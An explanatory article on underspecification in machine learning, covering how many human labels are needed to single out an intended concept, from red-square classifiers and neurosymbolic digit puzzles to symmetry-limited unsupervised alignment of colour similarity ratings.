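# How few human labels are needed to pin down an intended concept

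## Why training data can leave several meanings open

In supervised learning, a program works out a rule from examples that people have labelled, then applies it to new ones. The people usually have a particular rule in mind, but their examples nearly always fit other rules too, and those rules can give different answers on unlabelled cases. Excluding the unintended rules takes more human labels. Sometimes one is enough, and sometimes people have to label every doubtful case. The number needed depends mostly on how far another source of information has already narrowed the possible rules.

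### Red squares and blue circles

In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a classifier (a program that assigns examples to classes) whose training pictures show only red squares and blue circles. Suppose people have marked each red square "yes" and each blue circle "no". The rules "yes to anything red" and "yes to anything square" both fit every picture, and they would still fit after a thousand more red squares. The two rules give opposite answers on a blue square, so if a person marks one blue square "yes", that label rules out the colour rule.

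A *label* is one human judgement about one example, here a yes or a no. The *intended concept* is the rule or goal that the people giving the labels have in mind, here assumed to be "square". "Red" and "square" are *rival concepts* because they differ but fit all the training data, and anything else known about the task, equally well. Together they form the *rival set*, known in machine-learning textbooks by an older name, the version space. *Underspecification* means that the training data leave more than one rival concept possible. Redness is a *spurious feature* here because it goes with the intended concept in training but is not part of it. A *prior* is any preference among concepts that a learner has before it receives labels, whether its designers built it in or it comes from pretraining, which is earlier training on other data.

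Nothing in the pictures of red squares and blue circles makes colour the spurious feature. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) points out that it would be sensible to put colour ahead of shape when recognising traffic signs. The paper uses the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information required to do the task as people want it done. For the squares and circles, that gap is the answer to one yes-or-no question, whether colour is the intended feature.

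### Fifty networks with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues introduced the word "underspecification" to machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). Researchers already used the related terms "Rashomon set", meaning all the models in a class whose error stays below a threshold, and "predictive multiplicity", meaning that equally good models make conflicting predictions. D'Amour and colleagues focused on how such models behave when conditions change. In the 2022 journal version, they define a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong test performance.

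In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the pictures. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so their test scores gave no reason to prefer one to another. On heavily pixelated photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. A network's rank on one kind of corrupted picture could also be a poor guide to its rank on another. In language models, the researchers found that the seed also affected how much predictions relied on associations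 between gender and occupation.

Part of such a spread might come from harder test material, since error rates have more room to differ when every run does badly. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) checked this in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, using a newer kind of speech recogniser built around a language model. They adapted it to the same 460 hours of recordings six times with different seeds. The starting weights were identical, so the seed affected only the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. On unused recordings of the same kind, the six error rates lay within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a collection from a different source, they lay 8.57 points apart, and the run that had done best on the familiar recordings did worst. Divided by the average error on the same material, the spread was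 1.1% for easy familiar recordings, 4.7% for hard familiar ones and 18.6% for Common Voice. Difficulty therefore explains some of the rise, but the change of source explains most of it. Training on 960 hours of more varied speech weakened the seed's effect on the gaps between groups of speakers but did not remove it.

No one could write down the rival concepts in either experiment. The fifty networks made different mistakes, from which we infer that they had learned different rules.

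### Exact symmetries and mere ties

Two rival concepts can fit the labels equally well in two different situations, and it matters which one a learner is in. One is a *symmetry*, a swap or relabelling that turns one rival concept into another without changing the fit to the data. Suppose a classifier receives two digits for each object instead of a picture, the first for colour and the second for shape, and its training data contains only red squares (11) and blue circles (00). Swapping the two columns leaves this data unchanged. If the learner also treats both columns alike, it must give the same answer for a blue square (01) as for a red circle (10), so it follows neither the colour rule nor the shape rule. A learner with random starting weights will lean towards one rule by luck, and over many runs it will lean towards each about equally often. More red squares and blue circles cannot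 help, because something from outside this data has to break the symmetry, and the easiest way to do that is to label a blue square.

With pictures, the labels still fit both rules, but the swap now changes the learner's position, because a single pixel inside the object reveals its colour, while its shape depends on the relative positions of many pixels. The data don't favour either rule, so the learner's prior decides between them. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested which properties neural networks favour in such cases. The researchers made training sets of simple drawn objects in which colour, shape, size and orientation always varied together, so each property alone predicted the label perfectly. They trained three types of neural network, ten times each from different starting weights, and then tested them on objects in which the properties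 no longer varied together. All three types sorted by colour, with an accuracy near 100% when the answers were scored by colour. For two of the types, accuracy scored by any other property was 33.3%, the rate expected from guessing among three classes. When the researchers left out colour, the networks favoured size instead. Their explanation is that rules with short descriptions occupy far more of the space of possible network weights, so training is more likely to end at one of them.

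If people had meant "shape", all of those networks would have been wrong in the same way. Repeated training runs may agree only because they share a prior, so their agreement is no evidence that they have found the intended concept.

People would quite probably have meant shape. From about the age of two, children extend a new name to solid objects of the same shape rather than those of the same size, colour or texture, according to *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022). A network's prior can also favour shape. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied networks that had trained on ImageNet and could learn a new category from a single example, and found that they relied on shape more than colour. The strength of this preference varied a great deal with the random seed, although the networks'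 accuracy was nearly the same. Labellers need fewer labels when the network's prior happens to match what they mean, but training data that fits both meanings equally well can't show whether it does.

D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology that falls between the two situations. Early in an epidemic, almost everyone can still catch the disease, and the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes the disease on and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts therefore determine only the difference between β and 1/D. The growth rate is 0.2 a day both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.4 and D = 5. Yet in the standard model, the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 15%. The pair a fitting program returns depends on its starting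 values. The two pairs fit equally well only while few people are immune, so later case counts will distinguish them without any human judgement, but too late for the forecast.

### How many rivals a label can exclude

A yes-or-no label divides the rival set in two, the rules that give "yes" for the example and the rules that give "no", and the answer discards one of the two parts. A lucky answer may discard more than half of the rivals. No choice of example can guarantee more than half, however, because the answer may always fall on the larger side. Eight rivals thus go to four, then two, then one, and picking one out of eight takes at least three labels if it is to work whichever rival is the intended one. In general, N rivals need at least log₂ N labels, rounded up. The unit here is the *bit*, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Choosing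 among eight equally likely rivals takes three bits. A label on another red square supplies none, since both rules had already given "yes". (Labels with more than two possible values, such as digits, can carry more than one bit each.)

The halving argument gives a minimum, and the number of labels actually needed can be much higher. Tom Mitchell's textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* compares the ideal strategy to the game of twenty questions, but notes that an example which splits the rivals evenly may not exist. If eight rivals each give "yes" for a different single object and "no" for everything else, each "no" label removes only one rival, and it may take seven labels to finish. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives conditions under which a fairly even split always exists, which keeps the number of labels within a constant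 factor of log N.

People also make mistakes. If a labeller gets one answer in ten wrong, three labels will all be right only 73% of the time. The simplest remedy Nowak considers is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. With five answers to each question, fifteen labels in all, the chance of getting all three right rises to 97%. This assumes that the mistakes are independent, but a person who has misunderstood the task will make the same mistake all five times.

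If the training data leaves open every possible way of labelling twenty doubtful examples, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rival meanings. Each human label rules out exactly half of those that remain, because for every rival that labels an example "yes" there is another that labels it "no" and agrees on the other nineteen. Singling out one meaning therefore takes all twenty labels, so people have to label every doubtful example themselves and the learner contributes nothing.

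Mitchell's chapter shows how restricting the possible rules reduces the number of labels needed. In its example, a learner has to work out on which days Aldo enjoys his water sport, using six facts about the weather and the water that allow 96 kinds of day. If the rule must be a plain list of required conditions, such as "sunny, with a strong wind", there are 973 possible rules, and ten well-chosen labels could in principle be enough. If the rule can be any set of days, there are 2⁹⁶ possible rules, and all 96 kinds of day need a label. According to the chapter, a learner without assumptions has "no rational basis for classifying any unseen instances".

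Even the example of the red and blue shapes depends on such a restriction. One label was enough only because somebody had already decided that the rule was about colour alone or shape alone. "Red and square" and "red or square" also fit the original pictures. If both are allowed, there are four possible rules, and a "yes" on the blue square leaves two of them, "square" and "red or square". Separating those takes a second label, on a red circle. Whenever a few labels are enough, a restriction, a prior or further data has already narrowed the set of possible rules.

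### Choosing examples and using words

The halving argument also assumes that someone chooses the examples well. A *targeted label* is a label on an example chosen because the rival concepts disagree about it, and a *random label* is a label on an example chosen without regard to where they disagree. Suppose the only rivals are "red" and "square", and one picture in twenty shows a blue square or a red circle. One targeted label is enough to decide between the rivals, but it takes 59 random labels to have a 95% chance of including even one picture that distinguishes them. Labels on the other pictures don't help, because the rivals agree about those.

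Targeting labels requires first finding where the possible meanings disagree. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with *unlabelled data*, examples that no human has judged. If all the cows in the training pictures stand on grass and all the camels on sand, their method trains several classifiers that fit those pictures but give different answers on the unlabelled ones. A label on one cow in the desert then shows which classifier to keep. Tamkin and colleagues let the model pick the pictures it is least certain about. On photographs of birds whose background usually predicts the label, this needed a fifth as many labels as random choice, but only pretrained models benefited; the others gained nothing or did worse. Neither method can select a cow in the desert if the unlabelled collection contains none.

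A description in words can do more than either kind of label. "Go by shape and ignore colour" excludes "red", "red and square" and "red or square", along with rules about colour that nobody has thought to list. But descriptions can have several readings too. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports tests in which language models wrote computer programs from incomplete task descriptions. On a large fraction of the tasks, the models chose the same reading on every attempt, so their output gave no sign that the description had others. The missing information still reduced accuracy, but much less, when the descriptions came with sample inputs and outputs, which serve as labels.

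A count of labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the rival meanings are, who lists them and which of them a label can tell apart. In the coloured-shapes example, the rivals are "red" and "square", the person who made up the example lists them, and one label on a blue square or a red circle is enough to tell them apart. For D'Amour's fifty image networks, nobody can say what the rivals are, and a labeller who wanted to choose among the networks would first have to find pictures on which they differ.

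## Digit puzzles where the rival meanings can be counted

A *neurosymbolic* system combines a neural network, which turns pictures into symbols, with logical rules, which turn the symbols into an answer. In a standard exercise, the system receives two pictures of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and is trained only on their sum, for example 9 for a 4 and a 5. Nobody labels the individual digits, so the network must learn which shapes stand for which digits from the sums. A rival concept is a complete mapping from shapes to digits. Because the digits are few and the rules are explicit, a computer can list every rival, which nobody could do for the fifty image networks.

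*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes *reasoning shortcuts*, in which a system gives the right answers and obeys the rules but attaches the wrong meanings to its symbols. Suppose the training data contains only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4 gets both right. There are 60 mappings that fit, because there are ten ways to make 9 from two digits in order and six ways to make 5. More handwritten examples of the same two sums would not rule out any of these mappings.

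If the data covers every pair of digits and the same network reads both pictures, only the intended mapping fits the sums. For example, two pictures of a 7 come with the answer 14, and 7 is the only digit that gives 14 when added to itself. The sums therefore determine the meaning of every digit without human labels.

Some rules, however, leave rival meanings even when the data is complete. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights and vice versa still stops at the right moments. The confusion becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then drive on when there are people in the road.

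### Eight mappings and two labels

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, analyse a puzzle small enough to solve by hand. Four symbols, here called A, B, C and D, stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, each for a different one. The intended mapping is A = 0, B = 1, C = 2 and D = 3, but the system knows only two rules:

A + D = 3 and B + C = 3.

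The only pairs of different digits that add up to 3 are 0 with 3 and 1 with 2. Either pair can go to A and D, which leaves the other for B and C, and the digits within each pair can go in either order. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 mappings. With the digits in the order A, B, C, D, they are 0123, 0213, 1032, 1302, 2031, 2301, 3120 and 3210.

Now a person labels A as 0. D must then be 3, so only 0123 and 0213 remain. A second label, B = 1, leaves 0123. The first label always cuts the eight mappings to two, whichever symbol it concerns, because each of the four digits appears twice in each position. (The paper's opening example gives four as the number left after one label, but its later worked examples agree with the list above.)

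The choice of the second symbol to label matters. Once A is labeled, labeling D adds nothing, since the first rule already determines D. The two rules share no symbol, so labeling A or D cannot show which way round B and C go.

If several symbols may stand for the same digit, there are 16 mappings, four for each sum. Two labels are still enough, one for each sum. Requiring every symbol to have its own digit therefore halves the number of rival mappings here but doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

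### The fewest and the most labels

The halving argument for yes-or-no labels extends to labels with r possible values. Each question splits the N mappings that fit the rules into at most r groups. If the true answer always falls in the largest group, at least N/rᑫ mappings remain after q labels, so the learner needs at least logᵣ N labels, rounded up. For eight mappings and four digits, log₄ 8 = 1.5, so no method can guarantee success with fewer than two labels.

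The number of labels needed is at most the number of symbols on which at least two of the mappings disagree. If all of those symbols are labeled, any mapping that fits the labels matches the intended one on them. It also matches on the remaining symbols, where all the mappings agree, so it is the intended mapping. In the puzzle the mappings disagree on all four symbols, so this upper bound is four, twice the number needed.

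Takemura and colleagues also prove a bound for a learner that always asks about the symbol with the most possible values left. Every question rules out at least one unintended mapping, so the learner never needs more questions than there are unintended mappings or disputed symbols, whichever is fewer.

The number of labels needed can lie strictly between the lower and upper bounds. Suppose ten symbols stand for the ten digits, each for a different one, with no other rules. There are then 10! = 3,628,800 possible mappings. The lower bound is seven labels and the upper bound is ten, but nine are needed. After eight labels, the last two symbols could still match the two remaining digits in either order, and a ninth label settles both.

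In another of the paper's puzzles, one label is enough to settle the meaning of every symbol. The symbols A, B and C stand for 0, 1 and 2. B must be one more than A, and C one more than B, with 2 wrapping around to 0. Three mappings of ABC fit these rules, namely 012, 120 and 201. Labeling any one symbol determines the other two, because the rules link all three. The four-symbol puzzle needs a label for each sum, because nothing links the two sums.

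The clock puzzle also shows that swapping the meanings of two symbols and checking whether the rules still hold can miss shortcuts. Every such swap breaks a rule here, but the puzzle still has two unintended mappings, which the test misses because each changes the meanings of all three digits at once. A swap that works proves that the intended mapping has a rival, but failing to find one doesn't rule out rivals.

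### Teachers and learners

These bounds concern a learner that chooses its questions without knowing the answers. In *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995), Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied a helpful teacher, who knows the intended concept and chooses the examples. For each concept, the teacher needs some minimum number of labelled examples to rule out all its rivals. The *teaching dimension* is the largest of these minimums.

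A teacher never needs more examples than the best learner needs questions in the worst case. The labels that let a learner identify a concept fit only that concept, so a teacher could show the same ones. Often a teacher needs far fewer. For example, if the possible rules are "yes to every number from t upwards", with t anywhere from 1 to 1,024, a learner needs ten questions to find t by repeated halving. A teacher can convey t = 700 with two labels, "no" for 699 and "yes" for 700.

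Adding a single rival can also change the teaching dimension sharply. The last section described eight rivals that each give "yes" for a different single object. A learner may need seven labels to find the right rival, but a teacher needs only one, for the object that gets a "yes". Adding "no to everything" as a ninth rival raises the teaching dimension from one to eight. Teaching that rule takes all eight labels, since any object the teacher leaves out might be the one that gets a "yes".

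In the four-symbol puzzle a teacher has no advantage, because every first label leaves two mappings. In practice, a teacher has to know the rival meanings as well as the intended one, and people who label data often don't know what else the system could take them to mean.

### Counts on eight benchmark tasks

Takemura and colleagues tested a repair program on eight tasks from a public benchmark suite. The program searches for an unintended mapping that obeys the rules, picks a symbol that it maps wrongly, and *pins* that symbol to its intended value. It repeats this until no unintended mapping is left. A pin serves as a label, and the program acts as a teacher because it uses the intended mapping throughout, though it does not search for the smallest set of pins. Four of the tasks use MNIST digits, Kandinsky and CLE4EVR use simple coloured objects, and BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA use driving scenes.

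| Task | Symbols | Unintended mappings | Unintended one-to-one mappings | Symbols pinned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 | repair failed |
| BDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
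| SDD-OIA | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | repair failed |

The search stopped at 10,000 mappings, and the last column allows several symbols to share a meaning.

The training data in MNIST-EvenOdd contains four sums of even digits (0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8) and four of odd digits (1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9). If the network reads the 6 as some digit a, the sums force it to read the 0 as 6 − a, the 4 as 10 − a, the 8 as 2 + a and the 2 as 8 − a. All of these are single digits only when a is between 1 and 6, which gives six mappings for the even digits. The odd digits also have six, so there are 36 combined mappings, including the intended one. No sum mixes even and odd digits, so two labels, one for each group, are needed to identify the intended mapping. If every symbol must have its own digit, the only rival left reads all the even digits as odd and all the odd digits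 as even, and one label excludes it.

The program pinned every symbol on Kandinsky and BDD-OIA, so the rules saved no labels. The number needed is probably lower. For the tasks without digits, the researchers derived the rules from two to eight handmade samples and reduced Kandinsky from 18 symbols to 8. The full training data might exclude many more mappings. A better choice of pins might also have required fewer labels.

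The two failures are puzzling because the paper's theorem implies that the repair must succeed. Once the program pins a symbol, all the remaining mappings agree on it, so the program never picks it again. It should therefore finish within 8 pins on CLE4EVR and 21 on SDD-OIA, and it had 100 rounds. Takemura and colleagues attribute the SDD-OIA failure to weak rules, under which each pin excludes too few mappings, and relate it to the difficulty of finding the smallest repair. But pinning all 21 symbols leaves one mapping even without rules, and the program could use any repair, not just the smallest.

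On CLE4EVR, a version of the program that chose symbols at random succeeded in 80% of runs, with an average of 7.1 pins. On BDD-OIA, the random version failed every time, although the original version succeeded. The theorem implies that the order of pinning can affect how many pins are needed, but not whether the repair eventually works. The most likely explanation for the failures is therefore a fault in the program or in its description of these tasks, though the paper reports nothing that would help locate it. The failures are not evidence that labelling every symbol would be insufficient.

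### How hard it is to find the best labels

Takemura and colleagues prove three results about the computing effort involved:

- **Checking for rivals** is coNP-complete. If someone produces an unintended mapping, a computer can quickly confirm that it obeys the rules. But no known method can always establish quickly that none exists, and the time may grow exponentially with the number of symbols.
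- **Counting the rivals** is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.
- **Finding the smallest repair** is NP-hard, so there is no known fast method that always finds it. The proof covers repairs chosen from a fixed list, in which one item may pin several symbols at once.

The third problem is a form of set cover. Each label excludes some of the rivals, and the teacher wants the fewest labels that together exclude them all. A standard approximation is to choose, at every step, the label that excludes the most remaining rivals. With k rivals to exclude, this method uses at most about 1 + ln k times the smallest possible number of labels, or roughly ten times for 10,000 rivals. The method requires a list of the rivals, and making that list may be the hardest part.

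These results describe the worst case. On the eight benchmark tasks, the search for unintended mappings took about half a second or less, although on the larger tasks it stopped before finding them all.

### From one picture to a whole symbol

A pin fixes the meaning of every picture of a digit, but a person labels one picture at a time. One label can replace a pin only if the network already treats different pictures of the same digit alike.

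Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, build this assumption into the network. Their method turns each picture into a point and uses the labelled pictures to set a reference point, or *prototype*, for each meaning. The closer a new picture is to a prototype, the more likely the network is to give it that meaning. When a sum comes out wrong, the correction depends on these distances as well as on the rule. If pictures with the same meaning cluster together, labelling one picture per meaning rules out as many rival mappings as labelling every picture.

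They tested the method on MNIST-EvenOdd with one randomly chosen labelled picture of each digit, ten labels in all. They measured the network's digit recognition with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false identifications. DeepProbLog, a widely used neurosymbolic system, scored 0.04 without labels and 0.96 with prototypes. When the researchers instead used the same labelled pictures, along with more than 150 altered copies, to pretrain the ordinary network, it scored 0.55, so the difference came from how the system used the labels.

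By the count above, labelling one even and one odd digit should leave only the intended mapping. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried an older remedy that does this by labelling every picture of a 4 or a 9 and no others. DeepProbLog scored 0.01 with these labels, so they did not by themselves lead the network to the intended concept. The score rose to 0.96 when the researchers added a term that encourages a network to use all ten digits. The scores don't show why the labels alone failed. Training may have got stuck on a mapping that didn't fit all the data, or the network may have read the same digit differently in different pairs, which the count doesn't allow for.

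Prototypes also worked on a task with coloured shapes, where nine labelled images raised DeepProbLog's score from 0.25 to 0.94. The score dropped to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none.

Real driving scenes were much harder. For BDD-OIA, the researchers labelled 126 images with 21 yes-or-no answers each, 2,646 answers in total. The score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, and its variation between runs was almost as large as its average. A street scene contains many things at once, so the network may not represent two scenes with a pedestrian as similarly as it represents two handwritten 7s.

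### When the network must learn the rules too

All of these puzzles give the system the correct rules. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied networks that have to learn the rules as well as the symbols. One task is to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd or even. For the digits 0 to 4, they count 64 reasoning shortcuts when the designers supply the rule and about 100,000 when the network learns it, because a wrong reading of the digits can then be combined with a wrong rule that makes up for it. A direct count of the unintended ways to remap five digits without changing whether any sum is odd gives 179, so the figure of 64 presumably depends on a further restriction.

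In one experiment, each training pair was two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A network can get all of these right by reading every even digit as 0 and every odd digit as 1, then subtracting the second from the first. This gives 0 for two even or two odd digits, 1 for odd followed by even, and −1 for even followed by odd, which never appears in training.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested a network on those missing pairs. Without digit labels, its F1 score was 0.01, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kinds of pair. Labelling the digits in all the training pictures raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40. The labels identify the digits, but no training pair shows the correct answer for an even digit followed by an odd one. When they also trained the rule-learning part directly, on the true digits and the correct answers, the score rose to 0.97.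 Training the rule this way without labelling the digits left the score at 0.01.

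## Matching two sets of colours without labels

Suppose two people, or a person and a neural network, rate how different nine colours look, pair by pair. A computer receives both tables of ratings without the colour names and has to match each row of the first table to the row of the second that stands for the same colour. The rival concepts are now the 9! = 362,880 possible matchings. The computer has only the ratings to choose between them, whereas in the digit puzzles arithmetic excluded most of the rivals.

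Researchers call this task *unsupervised alignment*. Let D₁(i, j) be the difference that the first person sees between colours i and j, and let D₂ be the same for the second person. A matching π pairs colour i in the first table with colour π(i) in the second. The computer looks for the matching with the lowest score

L(π) = Σ [D₁(i, j) − D₂(π(i), π(j))]²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of colours. If the two people see the colours alike, the correct matching scores close to zero. The method fails if very different matchings score just as low.

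### Why more data cannot break a symmetry

If nine hues are equally spaced around a ring, turning the ring by one step moves every hue but doesn't change the distances between them. Flipping the ring over also preserves these distances. The *symmetry group* of an arrangement is the set of all relabellings that leave every pairwise distance unchanged, including the one that moves nothing. The ring has 18 of them, nine rotations and nine reflections.

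Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, prove that L cannot distinguish matchings that differ only by such a symmetry. Let σ be a symmetry of the first table. Applying σ first and π second gives a new matching, with the score

L(π∘σ) = Σ [D₁(i, j) − D₂(π(σ(i)), π(σ(j)))]².

Let k = σ(i) and l = σ(j). As i and j run through all the colours, k and l do too, so the sum covers the same pairs in a different order. The second term becomes D₂(π(k), π(l)). The first becomes the distance between the colours that σ moved to k and l, which equals D₁(k, l) because σ preserves distances. The new score therefore equals L(π).

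On the ring, 17 other matchings therefore have exactly the same score as the correct one. Neither more precise ratings nor a faster computer would separate them. Adding more equally spaced hues increases the number of ties, since a ring of 72 has 144 symmetries.

Xu and Kanan checked this on a simulated ring by running the solver from 5 random starts and then from 320. On a scale where 1 is the largest distance in the ring, the average distance between a colour's assigned and correct positions fell from 0.638 to 0.623. Picking one of the 18 matchings at random would give 0.64, so the extra computing barely helped. With nine irregularly placed points and the same noise, the solver found the correct matching at every number of starts tested.

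The nine hues came from a published experiment, and they form an even ring only in HSV, a colour model common in computer graphics. Human observers saw them as less evenly spaced. By Xu and Kanan's measure, rotating the ring changed the table of human ratings by 0.26, compared with at most 0.003 in HSV. That was enough to single out the correct matching, though the experimenters could not have known this when they chose the hues. The solver found the correct matching in 62% of attempts with the least search and in all attempts with the most.

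### Choosing better colours

Swapping two nearly identical colours barely changes the distances between colours in a set, and it does little harm. A check based on the smallest change from any relabelling that moves at least one colour would therefore rate a published set of 93 colours, which contains near-duplicates, as worse than the nine hues. Xu and Kanan instead consider only relabellings that move at least half the colours by more than a quarter of the set's largest distance, and they call the smallest change among these the *catastrophic cost*. In the worst of the colour models they considered, it is 0 for the nine hues and 0.33 for the 93 colours.

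The researchers then used this measure to pick nine new colours that varied in saturation and brightness as well as hue. They tested the colours on 93 sets of internal responses from twelve vision networks. For each set, they split the network's units into two halves and matched one half's responses to the other's, so they knew the correct matching. Matchings failed catastrophically 75% of the time with the evenly spaced hues, 15% with nine colours drawn at random, and 2% with the new colours, which the researchers had chosen without looking at any network.

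None of the networks represented the original hues as a perfectly even ring, so a near-symmetry was evidently enough to cause solver errors once the two halves differed a little. In a similar test with striped patterns at twelve angles, making the spacing slightly uneven left the failure rate about the same, while making it clearly uneven cut the rate from 52% to 19%.

### How many labels break a symmetry

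If the colours cannot change, a person can supply labels instead. Each label states that a given colour in one table is a given colour in the other. On the ring of nine, labelling one hue leaves two possible matchings, the rotation that moves nothing and the reflection whose axis passes through the labelled hue. This reflection moves the other eight hues, so a second label on any of them leaves only one matching.

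With twelve evenly spaced hues there are 24 matchings, and one label again leaves two. These differ by a reflection that also keeps the opposite hue in place, so labelling that hue doesn't help choose between them. A second label on any of the other ten hues determines the matching.

The *orbit* of an item is the set of places the remaining symmetries can move it to. Labelling an item whose orbit has m places divides the number of matchings by m. In the ring of nine, the first label reduces the count from 18 to 18/9 = 2, and the second reduces it to 2/2 = 1. In the ring of twelve, the hue opposite the labelled one has an orbit of one, so labelling it leaves the count at two.

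The worst case is nine items that are all equally different from one another. All 362,880 matchings then have the same score, so it takes eight labels to single one out, just as it took nine labels for ten digits with no other rules.

Every possible answer to a question leaves the same number of matchings, so a teacher has no advantage over a learner. The same is true of the four-symbol digit puzzle, whose eight mappings correspond to the eight symmetries of four evenly spaced hues, with A opposite D and B opposite C.

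In group theory, a set of items is a *base* if the only symmetry that keeps all of them in place is the one that moves nothing. The size of the smallest base, b, is the number of labels needed. For a group G of symmetries on n items, *Simple groups, fixed point ratios and applications* (2017) gives the bounds

log |G| / log n ≤ b ≤ log₂ |G|,

where |G| is the number of symmetries. The lower bound is the one from the digit puzzles, with n possible answers to each question. The upper bound holds because a label that excludes anything at least halves the count. For the ring of nine, the bounds allow two to four labels, and for nine interchangeable items six to eighteen.

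The lower bound is often a fair guide. *A proof of Pyber's base size conjecture* (2016) shows that b is less than 45 times the lower bound plus a constant whenever the group is *primitive*, meaning that its symmetries can carry any item to any other and preserve no division of the items into blocks. (The ring of nine is not primitive, because its symmetries always carry its three triangles of evenly spaced hues to one another.)

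Finding a smallest base is NP-hard, as finding the smallest repair was for the digit puzzles. A simple method is to label an item with the largest orbit at each step. According to *Greedy bases and relational complexity of diagonal type groups* (2026), this method never needs more than a constant times b log log n labels, where b is the size of a smallest base and n is the number of items. The factor log log n grows very slowly, and with base-2 logarithms it is only about 4.3 for a million items.

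### Ninety-three colours

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, collected the ratings for the 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people into one table and matched it with a table pooled from another 128, repeating this for twenty random pairs of groups.

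Between groups with typical vision, the method matched 51% of the colours exactly and placed the correct colour among its five best candidates for 94%. Guessing would give 1.1% and 5.4%. Many of the errors were probably swaps between nearly identical colours. When Xu and Kanan analysed the same colours, no attempt matched all 93 correctly, but none of the attempts that searched the most failed catastrophically.

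Matching also worked between groups of colour-blind people, with 57% of colours matched exactly. The rate was 3.8% between a typical group and a colour-blind group, even though the two tables in the researchers' example had a correlation of 0.66. A correlation is calculated after someone has lined up the colours correctly, so it doesn't show whether another alignment would fit as well or better. The matching probably failed here because reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people.

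*Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* used the same method to match GPT-4's colour judgements with those of people. For the colour-blind group, the method matched only one colour in 93, even though the correlation was again fairly high (0.67).

Kawakita and colleagues consider a successful matching necessary but not sufficient for two groups to have the same experience of red, and they draw no conclusion about experience in language models. Their result is also limited to groups, and they estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each.

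### Whole vocabularies and a few known pairs

Colours are a small and unusually regular part of what people have words for. In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) asked whether entire vocabularies could be matched in the same way. They built three systems of concepts, one from words that occur together in text, one from objects that occur together in photographs, and one from sounds that occur together in recordings. In each system, a concept such as "dog" has its own pattern of similarities to the other concepts.

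Roads and Love then sampled thousands of matchings between the text and photograph systems, and measured how well each one fitted the similarities and how many concepts it got right. With 10 concepts, the correlation between fit and accuracy was only 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Adding concepts made the task easier, unlike adding hues to the ring, because new concepts have irregular similarities that help to tell the old ones apart. They note that matching would be impossible if all concepts were equally similar.

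The experiment shows that the information needed for the matching exists, but not how to find the matching. The researchers already knew the correct one, and a program that didn't would have to search 300! possible matchings. Human judgement had also gone into both systems, because people had labelled the objects in the photographs and the sounds in the recordings. However, a version built from raw pixels still aligned fairly well with text.

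Roads and Love did not test what a few known pairs would add, but research on translation gives some idea. *A Survey of Embedding Space Alignment Methods for Language and Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes a method that starts with about 25 word pairs, uses them to estimate a mapping between two languages, uses the mapping to propose more pairs, and repeats the process. It rivals, and sometimes beats, methods that start with a full dictionary, often of 5,000 words. Word vectors usually have hundreds of dimensions, so 25 pairs alone would leave the mapping largely undetermined, and the rest must come from structure the languages share.

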